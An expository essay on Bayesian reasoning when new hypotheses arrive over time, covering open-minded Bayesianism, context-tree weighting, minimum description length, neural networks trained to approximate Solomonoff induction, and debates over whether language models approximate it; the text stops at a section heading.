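A reasoner may recover from one badly chosen hypothesis, because later data will count against it. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, ask what happens if new hypotheses keep arriving forever. Suppose the true hypothesis is already in the set. If only finitely many others arrive after it, the reasoner eventually becomes an ordinary Bayesian whose set contains the truth, and her predictions converge to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that if hypotheses never stop arriving, every version of open-minded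 Bayesianism whose convergence they can analyse, including the hybrid, may fail to converge to the truth.

The silent version fails easily. Suppose a coin lands tails 90% of the time, and someone repeatedly proposes a hypothesis that gives heads probability 1 on the next toss. If the reasoner gives each of these hypotheses a posterior of 20%, her probability for heads keeps returning to 20% or more and never settles at 10%.

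The hybrid limits the newcomers' priors, but hypotheses that fit the past too well can overcome the limit. Suppose the coin is fair, "fair coin" is in the set from the start, and the catch-all starts with half of the probability. The first newcomer takes half of the catch-all's original prior, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. Each one lists all the results so far, gives the next toss a 90% chance of tails and predicts a fair coin from then on. The reasoner admits the $i$-th newcomer $i+3$ tosses after the previous one.

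With each toss, the probability that each hypothesis already in the set assigns to the data falls by about half, while the newcomer's list matches every toss. The newcomer arrives late enough for this advantage to outweigh its small prior, so its posterior on arrival is always above two thirds. The reasoner then gives tails a probability above 0.77. This happens infinitely often, whatever the coin does, even though "fair coin" always keeps its original prior.

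Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is a "forward-looking" Bayesian, who treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as she did. In the coin example, she would treat both "unknown bias" and the list as having given the ten tails a probability of 0.0087, the same as the old set gave them. The newcomer's posterior at arrival therefore equals its prior of 10%. The idea comes from a method that Alexey Chernov and Vladimir Vovk used to combine forecasts from experts who do not always make one.

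A short calculation shows why this works. Let $a$ be the weight of the true hypothesis $\mu^*$ when it enters the set, and let later newcomers enter with weights $p_1, p_2$ and so on. Each arrival multiplies the weight of $\mu^*$ by $1-p_i$. Each observation multiplies it by the probability that $\mu^*$ gave to that observation, divided by the probability the reasoner gave. Let $\mu^*(y)$ and $R(y)$ be the products of these probabilities over all the data $y$ since $\mu^*$ arrived. Since no weight can exceed 1,

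$$a\prod_i(1-p_i)\,\frac{\mu^*(y)}{R(y)}\le 1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R(y)\ge a\prod_i(1-p_i)\,\mu^*(y)$$

Her regret against the truth is therefore at most $-\log_2 a-\sum_i\log_2(1-p_i)$. This bound is finite if the newcomers' weights $p_i$ have a finite sum and none of them is too close to 1. If all the weights come out of one reserve, her regret against a hypothesis that received 1/18 of the total probability is at most $\log_2 18$, or about 4.2 bits, from its arrival on, however many others follow.

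Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that the forward-looking reasoner's predictions for the next observation converge to the true probabilities with probability one. The theorem requires that the true hypothesis enter the set at some point and that the catch-all have a definite prior, which Shimony, Wenmackers and Romeijn all declined to give. It also assumes a rule that specifies which hypotheses will arrive, and with what weights, after every possible sequence of data. Sterkenburg and de Heide admit that this assumption may conflict with the idea of creative discovery, but they show that even an ordinary Bayesian's convergence depends in this way on her other hypotheses and priors. They suspect that the forward-looking reasoner's predictions about the whole future also converge, but have no proof. They don't address when to look for new hypotheses. A just-in-time reasoner who searches only after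 an alarm would admit fewer false hypotheses, though a threshold that stays fixed forever can still cause false alarms.

### Choosing a remedy

Ignoring past data adds little to future log loss. Leaving "unknown bias" at 10%, when recomputing the past would raise it to 54%, adds at most $\log_2 5.4$, or 2.4 bits, over all future tosses. Even if the past data would have made the newcomer almost certain, the extra loss is at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. Mistakenly giving a list credit for the past can lose more. If the list gets 93% of the probability, the old hypotheses keep only 7%, and the reasoner may lose up to 3.8 bits compared with keeping his old set. If he gives the list 10% and no credit for the past, he can lose at most 0.15 bits. Making either mistake once loses only a few bits, but a reasoner who keeps recomputing the past for tailored hypotheses can lose bits without limit.

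Priors based on program length let a reasoner use old data to judge a hypothesis that arrives late. A hypothesis that lists ten irregular coin tosses needs a program about ten bits longer than a fair coin does. This lowers its prior by a factor of about 1,024, which roughly cancels what it gains by fitting the tosses exactly. "Always tails" has a short program, so it keeps most of its advantage after ten tails. As long as the weights are fixed before the data and add up to at most one, the reasoner can discover the hypotheses in any order, even the worst, and recompute with the past data each time.

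Ville's inequality explains why. If the true hypothesis has weight $w^*$ and a group of rivals has total weight $s$, the chance that their combined posterior odds against the truth ever reach $\lambda$ is at most $s/(\lambda w^*)$. Further down a fixed list of all the hypotheses, the total weight of those still to come shrinks to zero, and so does their chance of ever reaching any given odds against the truth. Ordinary Bayesian convergence takes care of the finitely many earlier ones. The hybrid reasoner lacks this protection because her priors depend on when a hypothesis arrives. Her first newcomer gets half of the reserve whichever list it turns out to be, so the priors she would assign across all possible data add up to far more probability than she has.

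But the reasoner loses this protection if they choose the programming language after seeing the data. Most hypotheses in science or politics have no agreed program, and two people may describe the same hypothesis at very different lengths.

A reserve for the catch-all requires only a limit on the total probability that future newcomers can take, not a programming language. As the hybrid's failure shows, this limit is not enough if newcomers also get full credit for the past. Earman's worry about late arrivals is manageable. If the reserve starts at one half and each newcomer takes half of what remains, the twentieth gets about one two-millionth of the total probability. If that newcomer is "always tails" and is right, 36 tails in a row would be enough for it to overtake "2/3 tails", because each tail multiplies its odds against "2/3 tails" by 1.5.

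Sometimes, though, the reasoner has to act before more data arrive. If the food inspector gives contaminated strips a prior of one third and ignores the five tests she has already run, she still thinks a dirty kitchen is twice as probable as contaminated strips, and she may wrongly report the restaurant. If she counts those tests as evidence, she will almost certainly blame the strips, but she only thought of that explanation because all five tests were positive. She can avoid the choice by dipping another strip in clean water, because it will turn positive if the strips are contaminated but not if they work.

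## Summing exactly over a restricted set of hypotheses

A reasoner who weights every hypothesis before the first observation never has to decide how much credit to give a hypothesis added later for fitting old data. But she has to sum over all the hypotheses for each prediction, which usually takes far too long. Some families of hypotheses are regular enough that a computer can calculate this sum exactly in a few steps per bit. Context-tree weighting does this for predictors with a short memory. *The Context-Tree Weighting Method* (Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens, 1995) presented it as a way to compress data. Researchers still use it, for example in *Universal Estimation of the Fisher Information for Processes with Memory* (2026).

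### What a context tree predicts

A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and how many it uses can depend on what those bits are. In an example from Willems and colleagues, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was 1, 0.3 if the last two bits were 1 and then 0, and 0.5 if both were 0. The tree's three contexts are therefore 1, 10 and 00. It splits on the last bit, and its branch for 0 splits again on the bit before that.

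A tree of depth $D$ uses at most the last $D$ bits. The toy program "repeat 01" corresponds to a tree of depth 1, since the last bit determines the next. "Repeat 0100" needs depth 3, because the next bit is 1 only after three 0s in a row.

The reasoner knows neither the shape of the right tree nor its probabilities. For the probabilities, she counts the 0s and 1s that have followed each context. After $a$ 0s and $b$ 1s, the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator gives the next 1 a probability of

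$$\frac{b+\frac12}{a+b+1}$$

This is Laplace's rule with one half added to each count instead of one. It is also a Bayesian mixture over all biases, with a prior that puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1. On a thousand 1s in a row it loses 5.8 bits in total, compared with 10 for Laplace's rule, but on an even split it loses about 0.65 bits more than Laplace's rule. Willems and colleagues prove that its regret against the best fixed bias is at most $\tfrac12\log_2 n+1$ bits on any $n$ bits of data, a bound that Laplace's rule does not satisfy.

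### Splitting or not splitting

For the shape, the method averages two choices at every context shorter than $D$ bits: predict from this context as it stands, or split it by looking one bit further back. Let $P_e(s)$ be the probability that the estimator gives to all the bits that followed context $s$. The averaged probability is

$$P_w(s)=\tfrac12\,P_e(s)+\tfrac12\,P_w(0s)\,P_w(1s)$$

where $0s$ and $1s$ are the two contexts one bit longer. At depth $D$ no split is possible, so $P_w(s)=P_e(s)$. The value for the empty context is the mixture's probability for the whole sequence.

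Suppose $D$ is 1 and the data are 010101, preceded by a 1. There are only two trees, one with no split and one that splits on the previous bit.

| Context | Bits that followed it | Probability from the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 010101 | 5/1024 |
| 0 | 111 | 5/16 |
| 1 | 000 | 5/16 |

The split tree gives the data a probability of $(5/16)^2$, or 100/1024, which is 20 times as much as the tree without a split. The two trees started with equal weights, so the split tree now has a posterior of 20/21. The last bit was a 1, and three 0s have followed earlier 1s, so the split tree gives the next 0 a probability of 3.5/4, or 7/8. The other tree gives it one half. The mixture's prediction is therefore

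$$\frac{20}{21}\cdot\frac78+\frac1{21}\cdot\frac12=\frac67$$

### Why so many trees cost so little

A tree of depth at most $D+1$ either has no split or splits once at the root, with any tree of depth at most $D$ on each side. The number of trees therefore roughly squares with each extra level. There are 2 trees for a maximum depth of 1, 5 for 2, 26 for 3, 677 for 4, and about $2^{150}$ for 8. The recursion covers them all because multiplying two sums multiplies every term of one by every term of the other. At depth 3, each side of the first split has 5 possible trees, and the single product $P_w(0)P_w(1)$ includes all 25 pairs.

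A new bit changes only the counts of the $D+1$ contexts that precede it: the empty context, the last bit, the last two bits, and so on up to the last $D$ bits. The computer updates only these contexts, so at depth 8 it sums over $2^{150}$ trees with nine updates per bit.

The averaging also determines the prior. Each choice of whether to split a context halves a tree's weight, so a tree that takes $c$ such choices starts with weight $2^{-c}$. We can describe the tree in $c$ bits by writing 1 for each split and 0 for each context left unsplit. Contexts at the maximum depth need no bit because they cannot be split. This is Solomonoff's weighting with descriptions of trees in place of programs. With a maximum depth of 3, the example tree with contexts 1, 10 and 00 has weight $2^{-5}$.

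For a tree with $k$ contexts and weight $2^{-c}$, whatever its probabilities, the mixture's regret after $n\ge k$ bits is at most

$$c+k\left(\tfrac12\log_2\frac nk+1\right)$$

On a million bits of 010101…, this gives 21.9 bits, and the actual loss is 21.6. The mixture of four toy programs lost only 1.75 bits on the same sequence, however long it went on. Context-tree weighting loses more because it has to learn from the counts that the probabilities are 0 and 1. But it would have learned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 just as well, whereas none of the toy programs allows for noise.

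### An agent that plans with context trees

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which predicts with a version of Solomonoff's mixture and chooses actions by considering every possible future up to some horizon. It is not computable. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that replaces Solomonoff's mixture with a mixture over context trees. It uses a separate set of trees for each bit of an observation or reward, and the contexts can include the agent's own actions. To choose an action, the agent samples a few hundred or thousand possible futures from the mixture instead of considering them all.

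Veness and colleagues tried it on nine small games and mazes. These are some of its scores after the training needed for near-optimal play:

| Task | Training, in moves | Planning time per move | Average reward per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 0.5 seconds | 1.28 |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a biased player | 10,000 | 2.5 seconds | 0.25 |
| Listen for a tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds | 1.12 |
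| Noughts and crosses against a random player | 500,000 | 4.1 seconds | 0.60 |
| Three-card poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 seconds | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then play paper once. The paper round always wins and the other rounds break even on average, so the strategy earns an average reward of 0.25 per move. The agent achieved this. In poker, the best possible average reward is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent also did at least as well as two earlier learning agents wherever Veness and colleagues compared them.

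The hardest task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Each move took 26 bits to record and the trees had a depth of 96 bits, so predictions could use only the most recent moves, fewer than four.

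Veness and colleagues thought the agent could not realistically handle real images or sound, because an accurate tree would be so large that learning it would take too much experience. The agent needed random moves to explore, because a full Bayesian calculation of when exploring is worthwhile took too much computation. Their theorems guarantee accurate predictions only if a fixed set of trees within the depth limit describes the environment.

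### Keeping only the best hypothesis

Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978. In its original form, the reasoner picks the hypothesis that minimizes the bits needed to state it plus the bits needed to encode the data using it. If a hypothesis with weight $w$ takes $-\log_2 w$ bits to state, the chosen hypothesis is the one with the highest posterior. For 010101, the split tree needs 1 bit for its shape and 3.4 for the data, while the other tree needs 1 and 7.7. MDL therefore keeps only the split tree and predicts a 0 with probability 7/8, instead of the 6/7 obtained by summing over both trees.

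Finding the best tree takes about as much computation as averaging over all of them. *Bayesian Context Trees* (2020) finds the best tree with the same recursion, but takes the larger of the two terms at each context instead of their sum. The result is a single tree that a person can inspect.

Modern MDL includes more than this two-part code. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) gives a central place to normalized maximum likelihood, which takes the probability that the best-fitting hypothesis gives the data and divides it by the sum of these best-fit probabilities over all possible data sets. The correction that lowered "always tails" from 93% to 73% is a special case of this.

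Keeping only one hypothesis is safe for the next prediction when its posterior is close to 1. If the posterior is $r$, the probability that the hypothesis assigns to any event differs from the mixture's by at most $1-r$. In the example, this limit is 1/21 and the actual difference is 1/56. With context trees, more data usually brings one tree's posterior close to 1. *Context-tree weighting and Bayesian Context Trees* (2022) derives the long-run loss of each tree, which implies that omitting a useful split adds a fixed loss per bit, while including an unnecessary one adds only about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits in total. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that the bits needed to state the hypothesis also become negligible, because their number stays fixed while the encoded data usually keep growing.

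Before then, a single hypothesis can predict much worse than the mixture. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses with almost equal weights. One predicts 0s forever, and each of the others predicts 0s until its first 1, which comes at a different position from 1 to 999. Hypotheses with an earlier 1 have slightly more weight. If the data are all 0s, MDL always selects the hypothesis that predicts a 1 next, so its first 999 predictions are wrong. The mixture loses only about 10 bits in total.

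Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that MDL's predictions, like the mixture's, converge to the true probabilities if the countable set of hypotheses contains the truth. But if the true hypothesis has weight $w$, the bound on MDL's total expected squared error is on the order of $1/w$, exponentially larger than the mixture's $\ln(1/w)$. They show that the error can be this large even when every hypothesis is a coin with a fixed bias. If the set doesn't contain the truth, Grünwald and Roos report that both MDL and Bayesian methods can perform poorly, so averaging is not a reliable remedy.

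### A short program that defeats the trees

Suppose the first 20 bits of a sequence are not all 0, and each later bit is 1 exactly when the bits 17 and 20 places back differ. A few lines of code produce this sequence, so Solomonoff induction would lose few bits on it. But the sequence repeats only after 1,048,575 bits. Over that stretch, no context of 20 bits occurs twice, and 0 and 1 follow every shorter context equally often (except a context of all 0s, where the counts differ by one). Context-tree weighting therefore does no better than guessing for the first million bits. Raising the maximum depth would not help, because longer contexts do not recur either.

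A just-in-time reasoner who thinks of comparing two earlier bits can find the rule almost at once. There are 190 ways to choose two of the last 20 bits, and by the fortieth bit every wrong choice has made at least one error. However, she needs some reason to look, and if she already holds "fair coin" and uses context trees as her benchmark, the benchmark will not give her one during those million bits.

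She could also include the 190 rules from the start, since, as Veness and colleagues point out, averaging two mixtures gives another mixture. If she puts half the weight on the trees and spreads the other half evenly over the rules, her regret against the right rule is at most 8.6 bits, and on other data she loses at most one bit compared with using the trees alone. This works for any small family she can name beforehand. The computational shortcut can fail for larger regular families. Veness and colleagues mention three extensions of context-tree weighting whose running time grows exponentially with depth. The shortcut still works for some other extensions, such as *Partition Tree Weighting* (2012), which averages over ways of cutting the data into stretches and so suits a coin whose bias changes.

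### When to sum in advance

An exact sum is the better choice when the reasoner has good reason to think the useful patterns lie in a family she can sum over, and has enough data to learn their probabilities. For a tree that distinguishes all 256 contexts of 8 bits, the regret bound after 10,000 observations is about 1,190 bits, or 0.12 bits per observation. For a full tree of depth 20, which has about a million contexts, 10,000 observations are far too few to learn much.

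Under those conditions, waiting for a failure only adds to the loss. Suppose a reasoner starts with the unsplit tree on 010101… and adds the split tree when the depth-1 mixture leads by 20 to 1. She reaches that threshold after the eighth bit, when she has lost 9.9 bits and the mixture has lost 4.7. As with the coin and its uniform benchmark, she could have predicted with the mixture from the start.

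Adding hypotheses late makes more sense when the likely explanations have no common form that a computer can sum over, or when the right rule depends on distant events in a simple way. Context trees are still useful as a benchmark in these cases. On an alternating sequence, the uniform benchmark could never be favored over "fair coin", but the depth-1 mixture is favored over "fair coin" by 31 to 1 after ten bits.

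## Training a neural network to approximate the sum

When no recursion can sum over a family of hypotheses, a reasoner can still train a neural network in advance to approximate the sum. She draws programs at random, runs them, and trains the network to predict their outputs one symbol at a time. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later prediction takes only one pass through the network. Researchers call this meta-learning because the trained network can pick up the pattern of a new sequence from its first symbols without further changes to its parameters.

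### Why log loss leads to the mixture

Suppose we draw training sequences from the four toy programs in proportion to their starting weights, 16 to 8 to 2 to 1. Of every 27 sequences, 11 begin with 010 on average, and 9 of those 11 continue with a 1. If the network gives a 1 the probability $q$ after 010, its average log loss on that bit is

$$-\tfrac{9}{11}\log_2 q-\tfrac{2}{11}\log_2(1-q)$$

This is smallest at $q=9/11$, which is also the Bayesian mixture's prediction. The programs' weights affect training through how often each program is sampled. The training procedure never applies Bayes' rule or uses the weights directly.

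The same holds for whole sequences. If the training sequences come from a mixture $\xi$, the average total log loss of a predictor $\rho$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\xi}\left[-\log_2\rho(x)\right]=H(\xi)+D(\xi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The first term is the mixture's average loss, which is the lowest any predictor can achieve. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average extra loss, in bits, that $\rho$ incurs over a whole sequence. It is zero only if $\rho$ makes the same predictions as the mixture. A network trained to minimise log loss will therefore match the mixture if it is large enough to represent it and training finds the minimum. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) call these assumptions unrealistic, but they trained networks this way to see how closely they could approximate the mixture.

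### Networks trained on random programs

A universal machine fed with random coin tosses produces samples from Solomonoff's prior $M$. Some programs run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols and limited it to 200 memory cells. They prove that the frequencies of the sampled outputs converge to $M$ as these limits and the number of samples grow. When a program printed fewer than 256 symbols, they counted the network's loss only up to the last symbol, which makes the normalized version of $M$ the training target.

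Their programs are written in BrainPhoque, a minimal language with seven instructions, which move along a memory tape, change the number in a cell, loop, or print. The machine draws a new instruction at random only when it reaches the end of the program so far, which avoids generating code that would never run. Only about 0.02% of the programs print anything irregular. Drawing instructions with unequal probabilities, learned from these more interesting programs, raised this share to 2.5%. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the mixture remains universal after such a change under mild conditions, chiefly that every beginning of a program keeps a positive probability. They had not yet retrained their networks on the improved data when they reported their results.

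They also used data from random context trees and from 15 tasks such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. The trees were drawn from the prior that context-tree weighting assumes, so that method is the best possible predictor for their data. A single network had to learn all 15 tasks and was scored only on the answers.

They trained five kinds of network in three sizes. Transformers and LSTMs were the most successful. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, can look back at all earlier symbols, while LSTMs read one symbol at a time and carry a memory of fixed size. Larger networks did better on all three sources.

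| Source of the sequences | Baseline | Results on 256 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Random context trees | context-tree weighting, the exact optimum | the large Transformer matches it, and the large LSTM comes close |
| 15 tasks | the true source | the large Transformer is best by a clear margin |
| Random programs | a loose upper limit on Solomonoff induction's loss | all networks beat the limit |

The first result is the best evidence that training can reproduce a Bayesian mixture, because the correct answer is known. Context-tree weighting already computes that answer, so a network is unnecessary in this case.

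Nobody can compute the correct predictions for sequences generated by random programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead took the program behind each sequence, removed instructions that had no effect, and counted $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8 bits, for each remaining instruction. The total is an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff induction on BrainPhoque. They consider beating this limit an achievement because the networks are never given the program. But many other programs print the same output, so the true loss of Solomonoff induction may be far lower, and we can't tell from this comparison how close the networks came to that loss.

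Training for 500,000 steps on 128 sequences each used up to 64 million sequences. A particular string of 11 instructions comes up about once in two billion programs, so most such strings never appeared. For longer programs, the network has to rely on what their outputs have in common with its training sequences. The network's size also limits it. The large Transformer that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained has six layers, and they note that the obvious way to imitate a program of 1,000 steps would need about 1,000 layers, although shortcuts may exist.

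The networks showed some transfer to new kinds of data. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on the 15 tasks, and LSTMs transferred best to the context trees. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the Transformers' predictions got worse very quickly after symbol 256, and the LSTMs performed best. This is a serious disadvantage compared with an exact mixture, whose regret bound against each program holds for sequences of any length. A trained network is also computable, so by Putnam's argument it has a diagonal sequence too.

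Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues returned to the subject in *Algorithmic compression via pretrained neural networks* (2026), where they present this kind of training as learning to compress. Arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor whose files have a length in bits about equal to the predictor's log loss, so lowering one lowers the other. They also describe how far the Bayesian guarantees hold when the network is too small or the training imperfect as an important open problem. Li and Teng summarise the paper in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

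### Close on average, far off in rare cases

Li and Teng study this problem. They report using AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, then checking and revising them. Their results apply to any predictor $\rho$ whose average total log loss is within $\eta$ bits of the mixture's. They measure a predictor's error by summing the squared differences between its probabilities and the true ones over all symbols and all predictions. For example, assigning probability 1/2 to each value of a bit that is certain adds 1/2 to this total.

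If the sources come up in proportion to their prior weights, the network's expected total error exceeds the mixture's by at most $\eta\ln 2$ on average. For $\eta=0.01$ that is 0.007, which is negligible. For a single source of prior weight $w$, the guarantees are very different:

$$\text{exact mixture: }\ \ln\frac1w\qquad\qquad \text{network: }\ \frac{e\ln 2}{e-1}\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

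With $\eta=0.01$ and $w=2^{-20}$, the limit on total error rises from about 14 to about 11,500. Another theorem in the paper has better constants and lowers the 11,500 to about 7,900, but the term $\eta/w$ remains. A source with this weight supplies about one training sequence in a million, so the network can incur an extra 10,000 bits of loss on each such sequence and raise its average loss by just 0.01 bits.

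Li and Teng construct a predictor that makes errors of this order. The source prints one fixed sequence $z$, and $y$ is a prefix of $z$ to which the mixture gives a small probability $q$. The predictor copies the mixture except at $N$ places, which come after $y$ while the data still follow $z$. At those places, it gives each possible next bit a probability of one half.

Each change costs at most one bit of extra loss when the data reach it, and under the mixture this happens with probability at most $q$. All the changes together therefore add at most $qN$ bits to the average loss. The predictor stays within $\eta$ of the mixture if

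$$N=\left\lfloor\frac{\eta}{q}\right\rfloor$$

But if the data come from this source, they reach all $N$ places, and the total error over those places is $N/2$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $q=2^{-20}$, the predictor guesses blindly 10,485 times in a row, and its total error is more than 5,200.

The argument needs a beginning whose probability under the mixture, $q$, is barely higher than the source's weight, $w$. Li and Teng find infinitely many such cases for the universal mixture. Their source prints $m$ 1s, a 0, then $m$ irregular bits with no short description, and after that only 0s. Almost all the programs likely to print those irregular bits contain them, so $q$ is at most a constant times $w$. The predictor can follow the mixture through the irregular bits and then treat the endless 0s as coin tosses.

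Over the 256-symbol sequences that Grau-Moya and colleagues used, such a gap would barely change the training loss. If $q$ is $2^{-20}$, even 256 ruined predictions add only about 0.00024 bits to the average loss. The theorem shows that a network with low average loss can have such gaps, but not that training produces them. A network that has learned to predict another 0 after a long run of 0s will probably do so here too. We can find out whether a given network has such gaps only by testing it on rare sources.

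A reasoner who keeps checking her predictor against a benchmark does not depend on this. Suppose the beginning is 41 bits long ($m=20$) and she uses the gambler's scheme, starting a fresh uniform benchmark at every step. If the network then gives each 0 a probability of one half, her alarm goes off within 20 zeros, long before the network has made all 10,485 blind guesses.

### Repairing the rare cases

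We can limit the network's error on a rare family of sources by training on that family more often. If 1% of the training sequences come from the family and the network is within 0.01 bits of the new mixture, its average excess error relative to a mixture over that family alone is at most about 9 bits, however rare the family was before. This works only for families we can specify in advance, and because the limit applies to the average over the family, the network may still predict rare members badly.

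Li and Teng also suggest training on a higher power of the log loss, which penalizes a few very large losses more than many small ones. Squaring the log loss changes the term $\eta/w$ to $\sqrt{\eta/w}$, where $\eta$ now measures the excess in the squared loss, but it also makes the limit grow slowly with the sequence's length.

The choice of universal machine matters more for an approximation than for the exact mixture. If two machines can interpret each other with $c$ extra bits, switching between them adds at most $c$ bits to the exact mixture's regret bound. For a network trained on one machine's programs and tested on sources drawn with the other's weights, the bound on average excess error contains a term of order $4^c\eta$, where the factor $4^c$ is about a million for a 10-bit interpreter.

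All these results take $\eta$ as given, but a small $\eta$ is hard to guarantee from a finite number of training sequences. Li and Teng prove that the chance of a given shortfall, beyond what the network's size and imperfect training account for, shrinks exponentially as the number of sequences grows. The rate in their proof depends on the square of the smallest probability that the mixture gives to any possible sequence. If every 256-bit sequence is possible, that probability is at most $2^{-256}$, so the proof guarantees nothing until there are more than $2^{512}$ training sequences. Real networks may well need far fewer, but this proof gives no reason to expect that.

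### Are language models approximations of Solomonoff induction?

Language models minimize the same log loss, but on text that people wrote instead of the outputs of random programs. In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) claim that this training approximates Solomonoff's prior and that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) approximates Solomonoff induction.

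For any text $x$, one can construct a family of programs that use the language model to decompress $x$ and then continue it. Each program contains the compressed text, the number of decoding steps and a random seed for the continuation. Let $\overline M(x)$ be the sum of $2^{-\text{length}}$ over all seeds. It is at most $M(x)$, which is the sum over all programs that print $x$. Training lowers the model's log loss, which shortens the compressed text and so raises $\overline M(x)$.

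The argument is sound up to this point, but it does not support Wan and Mei's conclusion that $\overline M$ comes closer and closer to $M$, because a rising lower bound can stay far below its target. In the earlier example of a million pseudorandom bits, $M$ gives the bits a probability of at least about $2^{-2256}$. If the generator is secure and the language model does not contain the seed, the model compresses the bits to a file about a million bits long, so $\overline M$ is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

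The second claim has a similar gap. Wan and Mei show by calculating code lengths that $\overline M$, once rescaled, predicts the next token with roughly the language model's own probabilities. This is true by construction, and the same steps would make Laplace's rule an approximation of Solomonoff induction if it replaced the language model. The construction also uses a universal machine with the trained network built in, so it is open to Sterkenburg's objection that any computable method approximates the ideal on some machine. On a machine without the network, every program would have to include it, which adds 128 billion bits for a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each.

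Wan and Mei also tested four language models, giving them ten worked examples before asking them to classify text messages, emotions or news articles. In all 12 comparisons, accuracy was higher with examples whose correct label the model had assigned a low probability than with those it had assigned a high one. The gain ranged from 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence for Solomonoff induction in particular, because almost any learner would learn little from examples it already gets right. The experiment also had no comparison with randomly chosen examples.

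Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the claim. They start from the same identity that justifies training on random programs, which is that log loss is smallest when the network reproduces the distribution of its training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained their networks on data generated by random programs, so that distribution approximated Solomonoff's. With ordinary text, the target is the distribution of the text, and the objective doesn't give more weight to shorter programs. More computing power therefore brings the network closer to the distribution of the text, not to Solomonoff's.

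This proves that training on log loss does not by itself make a network a Solomonoff predictor. It does not establish what a particular network has learned, and Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could in principle learn a bounded version of Solomonoff's procedure. They consider Wan and Mei's construction compatible with their own result, and note that in a later version Wan and Mei explicitly assume that $\overline M$ is close to $M$.

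Testing the stronger claim in their title requires measurements. They gave 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, sequences of digits from a class of 177,591 programs. They compared the models' log loss with that of the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, which estimates only each symbol's frequency. A mixture that gives this estimator a weight of 0.10 can never have a log loss more than $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits, above the estimator's. After 24 symbols, the gap was 4.5 bits for the best model, 36.5 for the median one and 128 for the worst. By 256 symbols, three of the models closest to the limit had levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind the estimator, while others kept falling further behind.

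At least over these lengths, the models that keep falling behind do not act like a mixture with any reasonable weight on the estimator. The three models that settled do act like one, since a mixture that gives the estimator a weight of $2^{-13}$ may trail it by 13 bits. The figure of 0.10 is a choice, and the weight Solomonoff's prior gives the estimator depends on the machine. The models also put probability on symbols that none of the programs prints, which a model trained on text has some reason to do because strings of digits in text usually end. Zenil and colleagues exempt some newer systems, including Fable and Astra, which they describe as combining networks with explicit, symbolic model-building.

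Young (2026) argues in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that both sides need a better ideal to compare language models with. Solomonoff induction predicts a single sequence, whereas a language model trains on a large collection of separate documents and then predicts a new one. If the documents were joined into one sequence, their order could add misleading information, for instance if it were alphabetical. Young instead puts a prior over universal machines. For each document, the method multiplies a machine's weight by the probability that the machine's Solomonoff prior gives to that document, and uses the new weights for the next one. He proves that the complexity of the collection's true source bounds the total excess loss, so the average excess per document shrinks to zero.

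This ideal removes much of the disagreement about the training target. A universal predictor that had already processed billions of documents, like Ebtekar and colleagues' $M^q$ with the web in $q$, would also assign ordinary text nearly its actual probabilities. So a language model that matches its training text could be close to the ideal or could have learned only surface statistics. These two kinds of model would predict differently on sequences unlike anything in the training data.

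Good compression is therefore not enough to settle the question. Zenil and colleagues report another experiment in which context-tree weighting predicted the next bit substantially better than a Transformer, but was no better at recovering the rule behind the data or at extrapolating beyond the range it was given. They propose comparing sequences that a statistical compressor compresses equally well but that come from programs of different complexity.

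The sequence that the context trees failed to predict, in which each bit depends on the bits 17 and 20 places back, would make a good test. A predictor close to a mixture over short, fast programs would lose about as many bits in total as there are in the program that generates the sequence. One that relies on surface statistics would lose about one bit per symbol for the first million bits. Changing the two positions from trial to trial would prevent a model from succeeding by memorising a well-known sequence. The experimenters should also fix the programming language and the time limit beforehand. Because Li and Teng's theorems show how much an average can hide, they should report the loss for each rule separately.

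## Acting while some hypotheses are still missing

People often have to act before they have thought of every possibility. *Just-in-time Bayesianism* suggests that a reasoner can ignore small probabilities at first and restore them when her predictions fail. She has to ignore some, or her calculations would never end. But if she drops a possibility for good, she can't respond when it becomes more likely. In one of Sempere's examples, someone leaves a world war out of her calculations because she gives it a very small probability, so she can't update as the war approaches.

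### Ignoring small probabilities on purpose

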